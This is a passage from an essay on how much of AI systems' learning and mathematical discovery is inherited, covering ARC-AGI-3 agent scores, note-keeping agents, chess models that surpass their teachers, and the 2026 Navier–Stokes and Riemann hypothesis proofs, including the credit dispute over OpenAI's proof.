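| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
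| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the board.

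The gap between the two columns is good evidence that models learn while they play. Both setups use the same weights, so the difference must come from what the model retains of its earlier play. OpenAI had noticed this in July. The original setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, leaving it with a list of moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text.

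These models learned about each private game by playing it, but their general skill at such games may come from training on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train on them, and argues that this had already happened, deliberately or not, with the foundation's earlier puzzles. Those puzzles represent colours by numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number although its prompt didn't give the code. If developers have done the same with games, a high score shows less about how efficiently a model learns, because much of what looks like quick learning would be priors in Chollet's sense.

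The early scores may also have understated the models' ability. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The rebuilt games weren't exact equivalents, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. Still, some of the models' difficulty in the spring was probably in reading a grid of 4,096 cells rather than in learning the rules.

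The scores also leave out the difference in cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The testers got about $130 per session, in which they typically played nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### Agents that keep notes

A model's working memory is limited, so developers increasingly let agents save what they learn in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which Frieder entered in the foundation's competition. Each agent tries a few moves to test an idea about a game, then writes down the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. When its working memory fills up, it continues from these files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics processor with no internet access.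 Its weights did not change in response to the test games. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the competition's prize for papers, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code.

Notes can also help a model with unstated rules, such as manners. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had small models talk to a larger model that played a local person in China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. The small model had a goal, such as getting the other party to agree to something, but could reach it only by following an unstated local norm. A judge then scored its behaviour as −1, 0 or 1. In one version, the small model reread each conversation with its score and wrote down any norms it could infer, such as presenting a business card with both hands. The software gave it the notes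 from similar situations before its next conversation.

These notes improved the models' behaviour in later conversations and also helped in situations they hadn't met. Updating the notes once per conversation worked better over time than updating them at every turn. But the researchers took the norms from published guides to each culture, and the training corpus probably contains a lot of similar advice, for example about business cards. The scores may have cued norms the models had already learned in training, much as labelled film reviews cue a task a model has already learned. Even a norm that a learner does pick up this way came from other people, so it is inherited although the learner got it through experience.

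### Why the weights usually stay fixed

How long a model keeps what it has learned depends on where the information is:

| Where | How long it lasts | Which copies can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Until the session ends or older text drops out | The one in that session |
| Summary of the session | As long as the session, but with details missing | The one in that session |
| Notes in a file | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Any copy that opens the file |
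| Weights | Until later training disturbs them | Every copy made from those weights |

A model's weights can be changed during use, as Khurram Javed of Oak Lab wants, but one drawback is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material damages what a network learned earlier, because the same weights serve many purposes. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to single digits, then to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one.

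Another drawback is that a network needs a lot of text to learn a little. A person can remember the main points of a company handbook after one reading, but *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes learning from small, specialised collections of documents as "highly data-inefficient" for a pretrained model. Yang's remedy is to have a model rewrite the documents in many ways and then train on the enlarged collection. The added text contains few new facts, but it gives the training procedure more ways to connect the existing ones.

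Competitors have had some success with temporary changes to a model's weights. In test-time training, a program copies the model, trains the copy briefly on the few worked examples that come with a puzzle, and uses it to answer. This method drew attention in the foundation's 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the first generation of puzzles. The copy learns something in its weights during use, but if the program discards it after the puzzle, the original model is unchanged.

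### Do agents pass on what they learn?

An agent that reads another's notes is learning socially, like someone baking from a cookbook. If a file contains the note "touching the grey blocks ends the level", the agent reading it doesn't have to touch them to find out. In Frieder's system for puzzles with fixed examples, several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects and revises their solutions, so its answer depends partly on what the others discovered.

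An agent that reads its own old notes is a less clear case. If the learner is the agent with all its files, the notes are part of its memory. If the learner is a single session, the notes come from an earlier session with the same training. The new session then has to trust or recheck them as it would a stranger's, and mistaken rules can be passed on as easily as correct ones.

Transmission alone doesn't produce a ratchet, as the bumblebees showed, and none of these experiments tested whether agents keep improving on each other's notes. Most of the rules in the games are probably latent solutions, since an agent without notes could usually find them given enough moves.

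Developers can also pass what agents learn in use on to later models. Frieder's software records every agent's session as potential training data, and one of the versions submitted for each contest used weights trained by reinforcement learning. If a developer trains the next model on such records, every new copy may start with a trick that one agent found by trial and error.

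## When a model finds something new, how much of the discovery is inherited?

A model can outperform everyone it learned from without producing any new ideas. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models trained only on games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict each player's next move, good or bad, yet some of them played better than the strongest of those players.

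### Better than the teachers

The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose three players each find the right move in 70% of positions, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each player alone.

A chess model's probabilities work like this vote. Suppose that 40% of players choose the best move in a position, and 20% choose each of three mistakes. A model that predicts the players accurately will give the four moves those same probabilities. If a program samples its moves from these probabilities, it plays the best one 40% of the time, no more often than the players do. But it can also sample at a lower "temperature", *T*, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At a temperature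 of 0.5, the best move's share becomes 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 57%. At 0.1, it is 99.7%. The chess models beat their sources only at low temperatures, as expected if this explanation is right. Lowering the temperature can help even when the source is a single player whose mistakes are random, since the model can learn what the player usually does and leave out the lapses.

Voting doesn't help when players make the same mistakes. If all three players learned the same bad opening from the same book, the majority is right no more often than each of them. Voting makes things worse when there are only two options and each player is independently right 40% of the time, because the majority is then right only 35.2% of the time. Voting also can't find a good move that nobody plays. In the chess experiments, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. A model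 trained on players rated up to 1,500 gained little, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in those players' games.

By the source test this kind of skill is inherited, because people supplied the good moves. Only the consistency is new.

In 2025 Natalie Abreu and colleagues described two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. If one source is reliable about medicine and another about law, the model can follow each on its own subject. It can also combine what different people know. If one person knows who composed an opera and another knows where that composer was born, a model that learned from both can say where the opera's composer was born, though neither person could. Combining knowledge in a similar way could matter a great deal in mathematics, where a specialist knows a few fields well and a model has trained on papers from all fields.

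### Old problems and forgotten answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, some famous and others that have had hardly any attention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, and they have become a popular test for AI.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found published papers that already contained the answers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful because nobody had connected them with the problems, but the mathematics in them was entirely inherited.

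In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's proof-writing system Aristotle solved Problem 728, which concerns factorials, with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao called this a milestone. Nobody could find an earlier proof, but people did find similar results with similar proofs, so the systems had probably adapted a known method.

Another case from that month is harder to classify. GPT-5.2 proved problem 281, and a reader of the website then noticed that the result followed quickly from two theorems that had been known for decades. But the model's argument was quite different from the one in the literature. Either the argument or the result in a solution can therefore be new without the other.

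Later in 2026, an internal OpenAI model found what Smithsonian Magazine calls a "clever" solution to an Erdős problem from 1946. A clever solution isn't necessarily new, so specialists have to compare it with all similar published work, and they may miss something, as they did with problem 281.

### How the Navier–Stokes proof works

The largest dispute over an AI discovery concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

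Much of the strategy is older. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI and a rival team both relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes the problem as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the fluid's motion, *f* is the outside force and *N* stands for the equations. The method then goes roughly as follows:

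1. Start with a smooth motion and the smooth force that produces it.
2. Add a small, rapidly varying ripple to the motion. The existing flow amplifies the ripple until it dominates, shortly before the blowup.
3. Choose the ripple so that it nearly satisfies the equations without any extra force. Only a tiny correction to *f* is then necessary.
4. Repeat with finer and finer ripples. In the limit, the speed becomes infinite.

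The hard part is keeping the total force smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order. If a ripple in the force has height *a* and frequency λ, its slope is about *a*λ and its *k*th derivative is about *a*λᵏ. Suppose the heights shrink like 1/λ³ as the ripples get finer. The third derivatives then stay about the same size at every stage instead of shrinking, so the total force is not smooth. For a smooth force, the heights must shrink faster than every power of 1/λ.

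Tao (2026) notes that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained fairly regular, but not fully smooth, forces for similar equations. With a lot of help from AI models, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, obtained fully smooth forces for three simpler sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They announced this about 12 hours before OpenAI released its proof for Navier–Stokes.

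OpenAI's agents inherited the problem and the basic strategy. They added a way to make the strategy work with a smooth force in a fluid with friction, which the prize question required and nobody had published.

### Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's reply

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's system had inherited more than published papers. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Rumours of their progress reached OpenAI, and Scientific American reports his allegation that the company then turned to the forced version of the problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of a call in which he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. He also said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

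OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1, its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave separate groups of agents the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes question, two of which allow an outside force. One group of about 100 agents first settled the Euler equations without a force. Staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the effort began.

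OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's unpublished work. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products probably did not help improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who worked on the project, also denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

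That similarity is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so both teams had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Two teams that start from the same papers may well reach the same method without copying each other. As Buckmaster stressed, the forced version was an unfashionable choice, but it is in the Clay Institute's official problem statement, and OpenAI tried every version.

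The drafts can't have contained the whole proof, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unchecked proof for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations. Even if OpenAI had trained on every draft, its agents would still have had to get from that proof to the full problem. But the drafts could have supplied the trick for making the force smooth, which is a large part of the work.

The rumour also helped OpenAI by suggesting that problems of this kind had become solvable, and the company then spent several million dollars on them. Researchers who study apes call this kind of information "know-where". Willison points out that in computer security, hearing that a flaw exists can be enough to find it, because anyone can then set agents to look for it.

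### What would settle it?

OpenAI has the records of the run, including 2.7 million messages that agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes. These should show when an agent first proposed the method, which papers it had opened by then, and what the staff's prompts had suggested. If the idea first appears right after an agent opened one of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, that would be good evidence that it came from the paper. But the records can't show what the model had learned in training.

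That would require searching the training data for the pair's drafts. A search for exact wording could miss an idea that another model had paraphrased, and influence functions are unreliable when many documents contain similar ideas. Finding no trace of the drafts would be reassuring only if OpenAI let outsiders search all the data, including the synthetic data it had made from users' sessions.

A removal test would be more informative. OpenAI could retrain the model without any data from the two mathematicians' accounts and give it the same prompts, tools and number of agents. If the new model found the same trick, the drafts were not necessary, though the original model might still have used them. Only repeated failures would suggest that the drafts were necessary, because thousands of agents sampling at random won't follow the same path twice. Nobody is likely to run this test, because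 each attempt would cost several million dollars on top of the retraining.

An easier method is to compare the proofs for shared oddities. Scholars look for shared mistakes when they trace how manuscripts were copied, because two scribes rarely make the same strange error independently. Similarly, a pointless detour or an arbitrary constant that appears in both proofs would be much more suspicious than a shared good idea, which may simply be the natural next step after the published papers. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and mathematicians can check this because both sides have published.

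The dispute also matters to researchers who don't study fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

### Blowup without an outside force

On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as stronger than OpenAI's for that reason. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu also published a readable proof for the Euler equations without a force, a case OpenAI's agents had settled in September. AI models did much of the work on both proofs.

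This time the pair used a different inherited strategy. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the Navier–Stokes proof follows "one of the expected paths". It starts from a flow that a computer has calculated approximately and that is discretely self-similar, meaning that it keeps reproducing itself at a smaller scale. In the Navier–Stokes equations, a flow half the size moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time to go through the same motions. If the first cycle lasts one second, all the cycles together last

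1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds.

The speed doubles each cycle, so it grows without limit before 4/3 seconds have passed.

The second half of the proof shows that an exact solution exists near the computer's approximate flow, since the approximation alone doesn't prove this. In a simple case, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more, so there must be a number between them whose square is exactly 2, even if nobody can write out all its digits. Doing this for a moving fluid is much harder, but Thomas Hou and others had already used calculations of this kind to study blowup in the Euler equations, and Quanta Magazine calls such techniques the dominant approach in the field.

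The AI probably contributed more by carrying out a known plan than by devising a new one. This was not a minor contribution, since specialists had known the plan for years without managing to complete it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies that a known formula gives the number of primes up to *X* with an error of roughly √*X* at most, apart from factors that grow slowly. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the corresponding statement about a family of related functions.

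Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code passed a full set of checks, including one by a separately written proof checker. Within five days of the release, Claude and researchers at Anthropic had rewritten the code in about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed.

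The proof draws on a huge amount of earlier mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it uses "the full power" of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large research effort connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. The argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, in the view of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Rubinstein has begun to list the published results it depends on.

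One ancestor is an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems. To limit the number of solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated *m* times at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most *d*/*m* solutions. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with ten-fold zeros allows at most 100. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, but Alpöge and Claude found a substitute by chaining together many "theta lifts", an existing tool that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge, who wasn't an expert in that area, credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, about √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*.

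Every part of this has a history, but using such a chain in place of repeated zeros appears to be new. Claude also didn't make the discovery alone. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In August, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result about the same function. That attempt doesn't prove that Claude needed Alpöge in the autumn, since the tools and the model may have improved in between, but it fits his account of having chosen the direction himself.

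Nobody can say yet how new the ideas are, because hardly anyone understands the proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, whose validity a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. They wrote about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but the distinction applies even more to 17 million lines of code. A machine can certify that a theorem is true without showing which steps are routine and which would surprise a specialist. Until people understand the proof, they can't inherit its ideas, although other models can train on it.

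### Do people discover things any differently?

The only other Clay problem that anyone has solved is the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. He used Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing out a curved space. Richard Hamilton had introduced Ricci flow two decades earlier and planned to use it on this problem, but he couldn't deal with certain singularities, and Perelman found out how. Perelman turned down the Clay Institute's $1 million prize, partly because he thought Hamilton's contribution was just as great.

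This looks a lot like the Navier–Stokes case. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed a strategy but got stuck on the smoothness of the force, and others using AI got past that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. Mathematicians can admire Hamilton without denying that Perelman discovered something, and the same ought to hold here.

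The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an existing style or theory, and transformational creativity changes the style or theory itself. In April 2026, before the autumn's proofs, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argued in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that AI agents can manage the first two but not the third. They accepted that models could prove new theorems from established premises, but thought models couldn't come up with original premises, as the first person to work out a non-Euclidean geometry did.

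The autumn's proofs don't refute this, since people posed all the problems and most of the known ingredients came from existing theories. However, one reason given for it is weak, namely that an agent built on a probabilistic model of human language is subject to human limits. The chess models were probabilistic models of human moves, and they played better than the humans. They were more skilled and didn't play in a new way, but they show that a learner trained to predict people doesn't have to share all their limits, and rewarded practice makes it even less bound by them.

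Transformational creativity is also a very high standard. Most professional mathematicians never change the basic rules of their field, yet nobody concludes that they merely inherited their theorems. The novelty test requires only that a result go beyond the record, as the proofs of blowup and of the Riemann hypothesis clearly do. Objecting that the methods were old applies a stricter test, which Perelman might also fail.

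There is still good reason to check a model's discoveries more closely than a person's before accepting them as new. A human mathematician can read only a tiny part of the literature, usually remembers roughly what it was, and can be asked about it. A model may have trained on an obscure thesis or somebody's private drafts, and it can't be relied on to report this. Testing historical models on discoveries made after their training data ends avoids part of the problem, but no such model is anywhere near strong enough for modern mathematics. For current models, the standard for a discovery can be the same as for people, but the search for earlier sources has to be much more thorough.
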